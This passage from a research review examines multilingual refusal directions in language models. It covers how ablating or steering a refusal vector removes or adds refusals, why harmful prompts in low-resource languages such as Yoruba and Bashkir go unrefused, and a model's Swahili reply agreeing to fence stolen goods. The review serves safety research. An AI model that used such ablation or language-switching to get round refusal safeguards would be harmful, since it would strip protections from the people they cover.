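which means that it removed essentially all of them. In Bashkir the same vector raised compliance by only 9.8 percentage points, but Δ is 0.81, because the model had refused only 12.1% of the prompts to begin with. In Tajik it is 0.89. The correction thus reveals a strong effect of the English vector that the raw rates conceal.

The result for the Bashkir vector on its own language is much stranger:

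Δ = (0.722 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = −0.157 / 0.121 ≈ −1.30

The small denominator makes this look more dramatic than it is. Δ can never exceed 1, but in Bashkir it can fall as low as −7.3, compared with −0.05 in English. Small denominators also magnify noise. A change of two percentage points, which is within ordinary sampling variation for 572 prompts, moves Δ by 0.02 in English, 0.17 in Bashkir and 0.25 in Tajik. The data don't show that the Belarusian vector had any effect in Bashkir, although Ivanova reports a Δ of 0.13 and calls the effect weak but positive. The 95% confidence interval for the compliance rate after ablation runs from 86.9% to 92.1%, so Δ could be anything from about −0.1 to 0.35, even if the starting rate is taken as exact.

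But noise doesn't explain the −1.30, because the interval for that compliance rate runs from 68.4% to 76.1%, well below the starting rate of 87.9%. Refusals rose from about 69 prompts to about 159 when Ivanova removed the supposed Bashkir refusal vector. They also rose in Tajik, from about 46 to about 88. Ivanova describes these vectors as too weak or noisy to control refusal, but removing a vector that was merely weak would have left the rates where they were. The Bashkir vector evidently affects something other than refusal in the usual sense. Removing it may have made the model worse at Bashkir, so that it more often replied that it couldn't help or didn't understand.

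The Tajik vector also doesn't fit Ivanova's summary that vectors from strongly misaligned languages fail to control refusal reliably in any language tested. It removed about 63% of the refusals in Belarusian and 30% of those in English. Those are large effects, and neither percentage is based on a small number of refusals. Tajik also had a higher compliance rate than Bashkir, yet its vector transferred better, so a language's refusal rate doesn't fully predict how well its vector will transfer. Ivanova's description of universality as "graded rather than binary" fits these results better.

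### A poor source but a responsive target

Bashkir and Tajik can supply poor vectors without having a separate refusal mechanism. If refusal in Bashkir depended on its own direction, removing the English vector would have left most refusals in place, but it eliminated four in five. Adding the English vector cut compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Ivanova stresses how much compliance remained, which is what matters for protecting Tajik speakers. But the vector raised the refusal rate on harmful Tajik prompts from 8% to 57%, which it could hardly have done if the direction had no role in Tajik.

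The Bashkir vector may therefore fail partly because it is poorly estimated, as with Yoruba, since few harmful prompts pass the filter for refusal. Finding 128 refused prompts would take roughly 1,060 harmful prompts at the Bashkir refusal rate and about 1,600 at the Tajik rate. Ivanova does not report how many prompts passed the filter.

Harmful and harmless prompts are also harder to tell apart in these languages. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when two groups of points are compact and far apart, was 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. Ranking the languages by compliance rate gives nearly the same order. But the score isn't a dependable guide across models. In Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, Wang and colleagues measured a higher score for Yoruba (0.288) than for German (0.241), even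 though the model refused far fewer harmful prompts in Yoruba.

All of Ivanova's silhouette scores come from layer 30, where the English vector controlled refusal most strongly. The Bashkir and English directions are almost at right angles at that layer but more similar around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction is most similar to the English one around layers 20 to 25. Using a single layer chosen for English may therefore make the other languages look more different from English than they are.

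Translation is another weakness. Ivanova reviewed the machine translations without native knowledge of any of the three added languages, relying on fluent Russian and some background in Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir. If some Bashkir prompts lost their harmful meaning, the model was right to answer them, and a vector computed from such prompts would be further from the English one. One model and three added languages are also too few to show how common the Bashkir pattern is.

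It does refute the broadest form of the universal hypothesis, that every language a model can handle has an equivalent vector. Wang and colleagues had already given up that form because of Yoruba, and the Bashkir result shows that Yoruba is not the only exception. The claim that one direction controls refusal in many languages still stands, and the Belarusian result extends it to another language.

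### How much of the English direction remains

By intervening on the model, Ivanova could show what the English vector does to refusal in Bashkir. Oppong and colleagues asked whether harmful prompts in poorly covered languages move activations along that direction at all. They built LoDNA, a dataset in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. It extends Do-Not-Answer, a collection of English questions that a responsible model should decline. Native speakers corrected a machine translation of each question, then wrote a second version closer to how people in their community would put it. For example, in a request for help opening a fake bank account, the literal Swahili version uses "bandia" for "fake" and the localized one uses "feki", borrowed from English.

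The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. At layer 16 and the last token of the prompt, Oppong and colleagues computed the difference-in-means between harmful and harmless prompts, once for English (r_en) and once for each other language (r). Their main measure is the retained component, the length of r along the English direction as a percentage of the length of r_en:

retained component = 100 × (r_enᵀ r) / (r_enᵀ r_en)

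Because r_enᵀ r equals |r_en| |r| cos(r_en, r), this is the same as

retained component = 100 × cos(r_en, r) × |r| / |r_en|

So the retained component can be low because the two vectors point in different directions or because r is short. In the earlier example, (3, 4) and (1.5, 2) are parallel, but the retained component is 12.5 / 25, or 50%, because r is half as long as the other vector.

In the table, the number before each slash is for literal translations and the number after it is for localized prompts, both in percent.

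| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 / 2.4 | −0.6 / −2.9 | 2.1 / 1.9 | −7.4 / −7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 / 4.9 | −1.6 / −3.7 | −7.4 / −7.6 | 27.3 / 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 / 6.6 | 1.0 / −2.2 | −1.2 / 0.5 | −1.1 / −2.3 |

Eleven of the twelve model-language pairs retain less than 10%. With literal prompts, half of them are negative, meaning harmful prompts lie slightly further from the English harmful side than harmless ones do. The exception is Swahili in Llama, which retains 27%. The Swahili vector there has a cosine similarity of 0.463 with the English one and is 0.59 times as long.

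Dividing the other retained components by their cosine similarities gives length ratios between 0.28 and 0.60, so the retained components would have been 28% to 60% if all the vectors had been parallel to the English ones. The vectors are shorter outside English, but most of the loss comes from their direction.

Localizing the prompts made little difference. The vectors for literal and localized prompts in the same language had cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, and Oppong and colleagues conclude that the model groups the two versions together but connects neither to its English safety mechanism. However, the similarity is partly a result of how the vectors are computed. Both start from the same harmless mean, so if that mean is far from all the harmful prompts, the vectors will be nearly parallel regardless of the prompts' wording.

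### What the measurements can't establish

Oppong and colleagues never add or remove a direction, and they call their framework observational and their evidence correlational. They use the English difference-in-means at layer 16 but don't test whether it controls refusal, which Arditi and colleagues did for their direction. Their "English refusal direction" is therefore better described as a harmfulness direction. Some of the harmful prompts are also mild, such as a question about whether a business can sue a competitor for defamation and a request for antidepressants.

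Besides the geometry, they estimate how likely the models are to produce a standard refusal phrase, such as "Samahani" ("sorry") in Swahili. The probability averaged 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localized ones, which is very low, but the estimate counts only phrases on a list. When Llama received the Swahili request for a fake bank account, it replied that it was unable to open bank accounts. The native speakers took this as a sign of caution, though the reply doesn't begin with an apology. The two measures also rank the languages differently. Hausa had the highest refusal probability, at 3.6%, despite retaining almost nothing of the English direction.

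Poor comprehension may account for some of the failures. Qwen mistook a Twi prompt for Wolof and answered in French, and Mistral produced strings of Amharic script that weren't words. As a counterexample, Oppong and colleagues cite a Swahili answer in which Mistral agrees to find a buyer for stolen goods. They take this to show that the model understood the request and failed only to refuse it, but in their note on the example they describe its understanding of the prompt as limited.

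A more serious problem is that the harmless prompts came from different sources in different languages. PolyRefuse uses the same harmless prompts in every language, but Oppong and colleagues took their English ones from a dataset about prompt safety, their Twi ones from a collection of parallel English and Twi text, and those in the other three languages from versions of Aya, a multilingual set of instructions. Each language's vector therefore includes a difference between datasets as well as a difference in harm.

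Suppose that harm shifts activations by the same vector h in every language, and that the mismatch between datasets adds a vector g in English and another, g′, in Twi. If the three are at right angles to one another, then

retained component = 100 × |h|² / (|h|² + |g|²)

If g is three times as long as h, this is 100 × 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, even though the model represents harm identically in both languages. The real vectors may not behave this way, but values under 10% are compatible with a shared representation of harm if the datasets differ enough.

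The mismatch can't explain everything. Hausa and Swahili share a source of harmless prompts, but in Llama one retains −1.6% and the other 27.3%, so the language must matter there. A comparison with German or Thai would have helped show how much of the general loss came from the datasets. If German had also retained only 15% when measured this way, the African results would look much less striking. Oppong and colleagues write that no suitable control language exists for models of this size, but Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refuses at least 90% of harmful prompts in German and Thai.

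### Better-matched harmless prompts

Two other studies show how much the choice of harmless prompts matters, and on balance they strengthen the case against universality. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained a classifier on English activations from Qwen2.5-7B to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to nine other languages. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. With everyday instructions as the harmless prompts, the AUC was 0.991 in Swahili and 0.977 in Amharic. Some information about harm evidently carries over to these languages, even though Oppong and colleagues had found, in the same model, that the share of the English direction retained by literal prompts was slightly below zero in both.

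Balani and Panda then switched to XSTest, whose harmless prompts are worded like harmful ones. The AUC barely changed in French, from 1.000 to 0.993, but fell to 0.786 in Swahili and to a near-chance 0.561 in Amharic. Translation quality probably isn't the main reason. Telugu and Vietnamese prompts survived round-trip translation about equally well, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. The low-resource languages may therefore share with English only a rough distinction between crime and everyday requests, and a model needs a finer one to refuse reliably without refusing harmless requests.

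In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) avoided mismatched datasets by pairing each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of the same structure and length. They translated the pairs into 17 languages and studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. They fitted a refusal direction using a procedure that rewarded separating harmful from harmless prompts in other languages as well as in English. The direction separated them in most languages. In Qwen, harmful prompts lay 9.7 units further along it than harmless ones in English, and an average of 5.3 units further in the other languages. But in the lowest-resource group (Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese), the gap was close to zero in all three models.

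This is stronger evidence than the retained component is that harmful prompts in such languages fail to reach the shared direction, because neither the subject nor the style of the harmless prompts can explain it. It also casts some doubt on the Swahili exception, since Ifebi and colleagues found a gap near zero for Swahili in Llama too. Their other geometric result is weaker evidence. They trained a separate harmfulness classifier for each language, and those for the lowest-resource group were at about 85 to 90 degrees to the English one. But in late layers the Yoruba and Zulu classifiers did little better than guessing, and a classifier that has learned almost nothing would be nearly at right angles to the English one by chance.

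These measurements count against a universal representation of harm, in which any harmful request that a model can read shifts its activations in the same way whatever the language. But the English direction may still have an effect in languages whose prompts barely activate it. Oppong and colleagues found that harmful Hausa prompts in Qwen2.5-7B retain at most 1% of the English direction. Yet Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, raised that model's refusal rate on harmful Hausa prompts from 4% to 26% by steering it along an English vector at a moderate strength, though the same method failed in Arabic on every model. Some of the refusals that Faruna counted were probably statements that the model was unsure of the language, but the rest suggest that steering can produce refusal in such a language.

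## Whether similar directions and transferable directions are the same thing

The evidence for a shared refusal direction comes mainly from interventions, while much of the evidence against it comes from measurements of similarity. These results can be compatible because the two methods test different things. Ablating the English vector while a model processes a Bashkir prompt tests whether refusal in Bashkir depends on the component of the activations along that vector. Comparing the English vector with the Bashkir one shows whether harmful and harmless prompts differ in the same way, on average, in the two languages.

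### How both findings can be true

Suppose that activations have only two coordinates. The later layers use the first one for refusal, and the model refuses whenever it is above 2. The second coordinate reflects something irrelevant, such as how formal the wording is. In English, harmful and harmless prompts differ by (6, 0). In another language the model registers harm only faintly, and the harmful prompts happen to be more formal, so the difference is (1, 6). The cosine similarity between the two vectors is

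6 / (6 × √37) ≈ 0.16

Suppose a prompt in the second language has activation (3, 2), and the model refuses it. Ablating the English vector moves the activation to (0, 2), and the model stops refusing. Ablating the language's own vector moves it only to about (2.6, −0.4), so the model still refuses. Refusal in this language is therefore controlled by the English vector and not by the language's own vector.

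Ablating the local vector can even add refusals. The model initially answers a prompt at (1.8, −3), but removing the prompt's component along (1, 6) moves it to about (2.2, −0.4), above the refusal threshold. High similarity between the two languages' vectors doesn't guarantee that ablation will reduce refusals either. If the difference were (0, 6) in both languages, the vectors would be parallel, but ablating either would leave refusal unchanged.

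### Bashkir and Tajik

At layer 30 of Qwen2.5-14B, Ivanova measured a cosine similarity of about −0.01 between the Bashkir and English refusal vectors, yet ablating the English vector eliminated most refusals in Bashkir. The same happened in Tajik, whose refusal vector also diverges from the English one at that layer.

In a less obvious mismatch, removing the Bashkir vector eliminated about a quarter of Belarusian refusals but almost no English ones, even though the two languages have similar refusal directions. Harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated in Belarusian, so a small disturbance may be enough to make the model comply with some harmful prompts it would otherwise refuse. The ablation may also have made the model worse at Belarusian. Ivanova's comparison didn't test random directions, so we can't tell how many refusals would disappear after removing an arbitrary vector.

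### How well similarity predicts transfer

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, compared similarity and transfer for a related behaviour, unsafe tool calls. A tool call is a request by the model to run software, and it is unsafe if it advances a harmful aim, such as filtering out job candidates from poor neighbourhoods. They computed a direction for each language from prompts in Portuguese, English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, giving more weight to prompts that more often led to unsafe calls. They then added each direction while the model worked in each of the five languages. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the languages' directions and the average increase in unsafe calls, in percentage points.

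| Model | Average similarity | Increase, same language | Increase, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.59 | 59.4 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 24.3 | 13.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.90 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Ministral has the most similar directions and the smallest effects, partly because Bonás and colleagues steered it much more weakly. Stronger steering failed their limits on lost capability and response quality. Comparisons within one model avoid this difference in steering strength. In Qwen, the Spanish direction increased unsafe calls in Portuguese by 87.4 points, while the Portuguese direction increased them in Spanish by 61.6. The cosine similarity between the two directions is the same whichever one is used for steering, so it can't explain the difference. It is still informative, because Spanish and Portuguese have the most similar directions in all three models, and the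 87.4 points were Qwen's largest increase.

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026), which covers 17 languages but not refusal, also found that steering results differed from classifier results. The classifier's direction transferred less well between more distant languages (a correlation of −0.66), but the benefit of steering had almost no correlation with distance (0.08). The steering effects were small, so the study could have missed a weak relationship.

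### More than one direction

The difference-in-means method returns one vector for a given layer and token, but other vectors might control refusal too. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for them by optimisation. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until ablating it removed refusal and adding it produced refusal, with few side effects.

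They then looked for sets of vectors b₁, …, b_N, all at right angles to one another, whose mixtures would also control refusal:

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0

Such a set of mixtures is called a cone. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Some vectors in a cone work better than others, and in smaller models more vectors fail as the number of dimensions grows.

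If a cone of directions controls refusal, low similarity between two languages' vectors is weaker evidence that the languages use separate mechanisms. If the English vector were b₁ and the Korean vector b₂, their cosine similarity would be zero, yet either might control refusal in both languages. Cones also make the universal hypothesis harder to establish, because transfer of the English vector shows only that the languages share one direction in the cone. The other directions could still differ between languages. Wollschläger and colleagues worked with English prompts, so their results don't show whether they do.

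Vectors at right angles can also affect each other. Ablating one leaves the projection on the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers then receive a different input and may write less along the other vector. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a refusal vector at right angles to the difference-in-means, the activations in later layers became less aligned with the difference-in-means. A cosine similarity near zero, like the one between the Bashkir and English refusal directions, therefore doesn't establish that two directions work independently.

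For that reason they proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer. They found several refusal directions that came close to meeting this test. Ablating each one removed more refusals than ablating a random vector, though later ones removed fewer. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating four or more together worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction.

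They conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. Ablating the difference-in-means direction alone eliminates most refusals, so these mechanisms can't all be full substitutes for one another. If they were, the model would keep refusing after losing one. More likely, their contributions add up and the model refuses when the total is high enough. If so, the model could refuse less often in a language that lacks some of these contributions, while its remaining refusals in that language still depend on the same English vector.

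### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests for professional advice, of incomplete requests, and of questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Sampling noise can't explain such low values, because directions computed from different samples of prompts for the same kind of refusal typically had similarities of 0.95 or more, even with only 32 prompts on each side.

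When Joad and colleagues added these directions at full strength, all 11 had much the same effect on how often Gemma refused. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced answers about being an AI without feelings, and the one for incomplete requests produced statements of confusion. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as one shared control knob.

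The similarity is partly a result of the steering strength they chose, at which Gemma refused at least 92% of all prompts with every direction. At a lower strength, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse between 91% and 99% of the prompts it should refuse, but the share of harmless prompts it refused ranged from 38% to 82%. (Half of the harmless prompts were ones Gemma had refused without steering.) Directions that produce warranted refusals about equally well can therefore differ widely in how many harmless prompts they make the model refuse.

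Ablation revealed further differences between the directions. No single direction eliminated more than 14% of Gemma's refusals across a mixed set of prompts, whereas a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds eliminated 81%. In Llama-3-8B, the best single direction eliminated 39% and the mixed one 70%. The single-direction figures call for some caution because Joad and colleagues also report that removing their general safety direction makes safety refusals collapse. That is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% of refusals it eliminated in Gemma on a set made up mostly of safety prompts.

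Simple geometry can explain why a mixture works better. Suppose each direction is the sum of a common part and a part specific to that kind of refusal, equally long and all at right angles. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is typical of what Joad and colleagues measured. Ablating one of them leaves half of the common part in place. Averaging 11 directions mostly cancels the specific parts, and ablating the average leaves only

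1 − 11/12 = 1/12 ≈ 8%

If languages differ in the same way, a direction computed from several languages should transfer better than one computed from any of them alone. Bonás and colleagues have some evidence that pooled directions transfer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a direction they computed from prompts in five other languages reduced unsafe tool calls in Arabic by 22 percentage points, but they had only 11 Arabic test scenarios.

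The 11 kinds of refusal also suggest another reason the Bashkir vector differs from the English one. If Qwen turns down some Bashkir prompts because it doesn't understand them, the vector would partly reflect confusion, which has its own direction. Noise is a less convincing explanation. A similarity of 0.95 between samples implies noise about a quarter as long as the true difference, but the noise would have to be ten times as long as the true difference to lower the expected similarity to 0.1. The 0.95 figure comes from English prompts in Gemma, though, and noise could be considerably larger in Bashkir.

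This makes "refusal" too broad a term for the universal hypothesis. PolyRefuse contains requests about crime and abuse, so the transfer that Wang and colleagues found concerns refusals of harmful requests. Their finding does not establish whether a model also turns down an incomplete request through the same direction in German and in Thai.

### Safety features and language identity

A vector can transfer to another language and still carry information about the language it came from. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) investigated this in *When Safety Speaks a Language* using sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a language.

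Upadhyaya and Sikdar translated questions about harmful uses of technology from English into Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. They generated answers with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and used three other models to judge whether each answer was harmful. For every layer and language, they selected the five features that best predicted a harmful answer, the five that best predicted a harmless one, and the five that best identified the language. To compare two sets, they matched each feature in one with its most similar feature in the other and averaged the cosine similarities.

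In late layers, the similarity between harm features and language features averaged 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, with a high of 0.57 for Hindi in Qwen. In Gemma it was mostly around 0.1. How much the features mix therefore depends on the model, and Upadhyaya and Sikdar can't say whether the training data, the safety training or the architecture causes the difference.

When harm features are mixed with language features, steering with them can change the language of the output. In one experiment, researchers gave the models Vietnamese prompts, switched off the Vietnamese features for harmless answers, and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. Harmful answers from Qwen fell from 19.6% to 15.6%, but the share of lines written in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. When they repeated this with features nearly at right angles to the language features, the output stayed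 in Vietnamese and harmful answers fell to 17.2%.

The safety gains may be smaller than they look because the judges counted incoherent answers as harmless. After the first version of that experiment, 36% of Qwen's answers were less than fully fluent, so garbled text could account for some of the four-point improvement. Similarity to the features that identify a language also predicts loss of the output language less exactly than Upadhyaya and Sikdar suggest. Amplifying German features in Llama caused slightly more loss of the output language than amplifying Arabic features in Gemma, even though the German features were less similar to the language-identifying ones.

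In late layers, the safety features for English were the least similar to those for the other seven languages. In Qwen, the highest similarity between English and any other language was 0.25, compared with 0.75 between Indonesian and Vietnamese. Upadhyaya and Sikdar take this as a reason to doubt that transfer from English has a geometric basis. But Wang and colleagues had already shown that the English vector controls refusal in several of the same languages, in the same three models. Five features are a small part of an activation, and sums of quite different features can still be nearly parallel. The features also predict whether an answer will be harmful, which isn't the same as controlling refusal.

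### A test that would settle the matter

To find out which languages share a refusal mechanism, researchers would have to compute a vector in each language and test it in every language, including its own. They would need equal numbers of refused prompts from each language, matched harmless prompts, and a layer chosen separately for each language. They could avoid the ceiling problem by testing only on prompts that the model refuses before ablation, as Joad and colleagues did. Collecting enough of these prompts is hard in the languages that matter most, because models refuse so few harmful prompts in them.

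The test also needs better controls than random directions alone. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of its length, so ablating that direction removes almost nothing. A more demanding control is a vector computed in the usual way after shuffling the labels on the prompts, since it still lies among the directions in which activations vary. Bonás and colleagues found that random directions changed Llama-3.1-70B's rate of unsafe calls by at most 1.6 percentage points, but a direction from shuffled labels increased it by 46.5 points. That was more than the 27.5-point increase from the direction they had transferred from a smaller model.

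So far, neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik vector controls refusal in its own language, so their failure in other languages is not evidence against a shared mechanism. If a better Bashkir vector controlled refusal in both Bashkir and English, the two languages would share a mechanism. If it worked only in Bashkir while the English vector still worked in both, Bashkir would have a separate mechanism as well as the shared one. If a shuffled-label vector removed as many Bashkir refusals as the English vector does, the apparent transfer from English would just be general disruption.

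## Why harmful requests in other languages go unrefused

Even if two languages share a refusal direction, a model refuses a harmful prompt only if the prompt's activation lies far enough along it. Many harmful prompts in languages other than English don't reach that point, and researchers have two main explanations. The first is weak separation, where the model barely distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones in that language. The second is a shortfall, where the model does distinguish them, but the harmful prompts' projections fall below the range in which it refuses, called the refusal region. Adding a vector can correct a shortfall, but it can't make the model better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

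The following example illustrates the difference with invented numbers. A model refuses whenever a prompt's projection on the refusal direction is above 5, and the projections within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each pair of refusal rates in the table lists the rate for harmful prompts first and the rate for harmless prompts second.

| Language | Average projection, harmful | Average projection, harmless | AUC | Refusal rates | Shift | Refusal rates after the shift |
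|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8 | 1 | 1.000 | 99.9% / 0% | none | 99.9% / 0% |
| A | 4 | 0 | 0.998 | 16% / 0% | +3 | 98% / 2% |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | 0.638 | 0% / 0% | +3.75 | 60% / 40% |

In language A, harmful and harmless prompts hardly overlap, but the model refuses only about one harmful prompt in six. Shifting every prompt by 3 almost completely fixes this. In language B, no shift helps much. A shift of 3.75 puts the threshold halfway between the two groups, and the model then refuses 40% of harmless prompts while still answering 40% of harmful ones. A shift of 5.5 would make it refuse 98% of harmful prompts, but also 93% of harmless ones.

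AUC can detect weak separation but not a shortfall, because it depends only on how the prompts rank. Adding the same amount to every projection changes the refusal rates but not the ranking. AUC is also insensitive near its maximum. In Language A, the groups are four units apart, compared with seven in English, but the AUC is only 0.002 lower. A real language could therefore have a near-perfect AUC despite having both a shortfall and weaker separation than English.

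### Separation and refusal in PolyRefuse

Wang and colleagues favour weak separation. They call the less distinct clustering of harmful and harmless prompts outside English a key factor behind the failures there. Their measure is the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be its average distance from the other prompts in its own group and b its average distance from the prompts in the other group. The prompt's score is

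s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the silhouette score is the average over all prompts. The table sets these scores beside the compliance rates for two of the models.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, silhouette | Llama-3.1-8B, compliance (%) | Gemma-2-9B, silhouette | Gemma-2-9B, compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 1.9 | 0.306 | 0.4 |
| German | 0.218 | 3.5 | 0.288 | 1.4 |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 11.9 | 0.283 | 3.1 |
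| Thai | 0.241 | 10.0 | 0.276 | 4.5 |
| Korean | 0.253 | 29.2 | 0.287 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 82.9 | 0.230 | 56.6 |

Gemma roughly fits the weak-separation account, since Yoruba has both the lowest silhouette score and by far the highest compliance rate. Llama doesn't fit it, because its compliance tends to rise with the silhouette score across the five non-English languages in the table, whereas weak separation predicts that it should fall. For example, Yoruba scores higher than German, but Llama complies with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. German also has less than half the English score but almost the same compliance rate.

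Wang and colleagues explain the Yoruba score by saying that the harmful prompts form a compact cluster but are poorly separated from the harmless ones. The formula allows for this. The score is 0.5 when a is 2 and b is 4, and also when a is 1 and b is 2, although the groups are then only half as far apart. But this explanation weakens the case that poor separation is why the model doesn't refuse. Two compact groups are easy to distinguish even a short distance apart, so if the model still doesn't refuse, the more likely reason is that the harmful group hasn't moved far enough. The score also reflects distances in every direction, so the Yoruba groups could be far apart in directions that don't affect refusal.

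Silhouette scores vary between models too. In the larger Qwen2.5-14B, Ivanova measured only 0.085 for Yoruba, which does suggest poor separation there.

In two-dimensional plots of the activations, the harmful prompts that the models answered always lay between the harmful and harmless clusters. Wang and colleagues take this to mean the model struggles to classify them, but a shortfall in their projections would produce the same picture. In language A, the unrefused harmful prompts have projections somewhat below 5, and the harmless ones are around 0. The unrefused prompts therefore lie between the harmless prompts and the refused ones, even though the model separates harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly.

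Another experiment better supports the shortfall explanation. Wang and colleagues computed the vector from the average refused harmful prompt to the average unrefused one, separately in German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Thai and Chinese. When they moved unrefused prompts back along this vector, all three models refused at least 75% of them, and in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and language they refused every one. Moving refused prompts in the opposite direction had less effect on Qwen and Gemma, which complied with 20% to 38% of them. Llama's compliance rate ranged from 21% in Chinese to 100% in Russian.

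We would expect this asymmetry if most unrefused prompts fell just short of the refusal threshold. Suppose again that the threshold is 5, and that unrefused prompts average 4.5 and refused ones 8, so the vector has a length of 3.5. Adding the vector moves a typical unrefused prompt from 4.5 to 8, well above the threshold. Subtracting it moves a refused prompt from 9 to 5.5, so the model still refuses it.

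Some of the averages may come from very few prompts, because Gemma answered only about eight of the 572 German test prompts. The experiment also left out harmless prompts, and the same shift might have caused refusals of those too. It didn't include Yoruba, the language in which the two explanations differ most.

### Evidence for a shortfall

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, make the fullest case for a shortfall. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped these by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages: ten high-resource languages (more than 1% each), seven medium-resource (0.1% to 1%) and six low-resource (less than 0.1%). Across Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate on harmful prompts averaged 87.9% in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and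 43.9% in low-resource ones.

They then computed a difference-in-means from the ten high-resource languages together. They call this a harmfulness direction, although they calculated it much as Arditi and colleagues calculated the refusal direction. Ablating it in the middle layers nearly eliminated refusal in Qwen and cut the refusal rate to below 15% in the other two models. In Qwen and Gemma, this removed more refusals than ablating a direction computed from English alone, which is consistent with the idea that averaging over languages cancels what is specific to each.

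Projections on this direction still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the lowest values were far above 0.5. Some languages had a high AUC but a low refusal rate. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower projections on average, and Aziz and colleagues had to add more of the direction to bring refusal in Qwen to its peak. This matches language A, where harmful prompts still project higher than harmless ones but not high enough for the model to refuse, and adding the direction increases refusal.

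The refusal rates show a less clear pattern. For each low-resource language, the table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused, before any intervention.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.9 / 9.0 | 86.2 / 1.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 |
| Amharic | 4.4 / 5.4 | 72.7 / 14.4 | 9.8 / 7.0 |
| Burmese | 29.5 / 8.4 | 54.9 / 3.8 | 40.2 / 8.0 |
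| Khmer | 31.1 / 7.0 | 74.3 / 5.4 | 44.8 / 5.2 |
| Sinhala | 41.4 / 11.6 | 67.0 / 5.8 | 40.9 / 4.8 |
| Yoruba | 43.5 / 39.8 | 66.6 / 30.4 | 20.8 / 9.8 |

Models refuse more harmless prompts in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The average harmless refusal rate rises from 0.9% to 13.5% in Qwen, from 1.7% to 10.1% in Gemma and from 0.6% to 5.9% in Llama. A downward shift in every projection therefore can't be the only problem, because it would lower these rates. Llama's results in Swahili come closest to what such a shift alone would produce, with few refusals of harmful prompts and almost none of harmless ones. In Amharic and Yoruba, Qwen refuses harmful and harmless prompts about equally often, so its refusals barely depend on whether a prompt is harmful.

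Confusion probably accounts for many of the extra refusals. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and told it to count any reply that clearly declines or avoids the request as a refusal, so an apology for not understanding Yoruba may count. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an automated audit of non-harmful answers in Igbo and Swahili, in which only 17.9% were genuine refusals. In 79.2%, the model either objected to the language or failed to produce a usable answer. The 43.9% average therefore probably overstates how often models refuse low-resource prompts because of harm.

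The judge adds some uncertainty, but not enough to remove the gap. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 92.5% of 600 answers in the low-resource languages, and most of the disagreements were over answers that GPT-4o-mini labeled as refusals and the reviewers did not. Replacing it with a guard model, Qwen3Guard, changed the average refusal rate on harmful prompts by less than four percentage points in the four low-resource languages that both could judge. The choice of judge matters much more for Llama in Japanese, where the refusal rate is 57% with GPT-4o-mini, 65% with Qwen3Guard and 95% with a third judge, PolyGuard. This spread makes Llama's apparent weakness in Japanese too uncertain to base an explanation on.

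### The objection from harmless prompts

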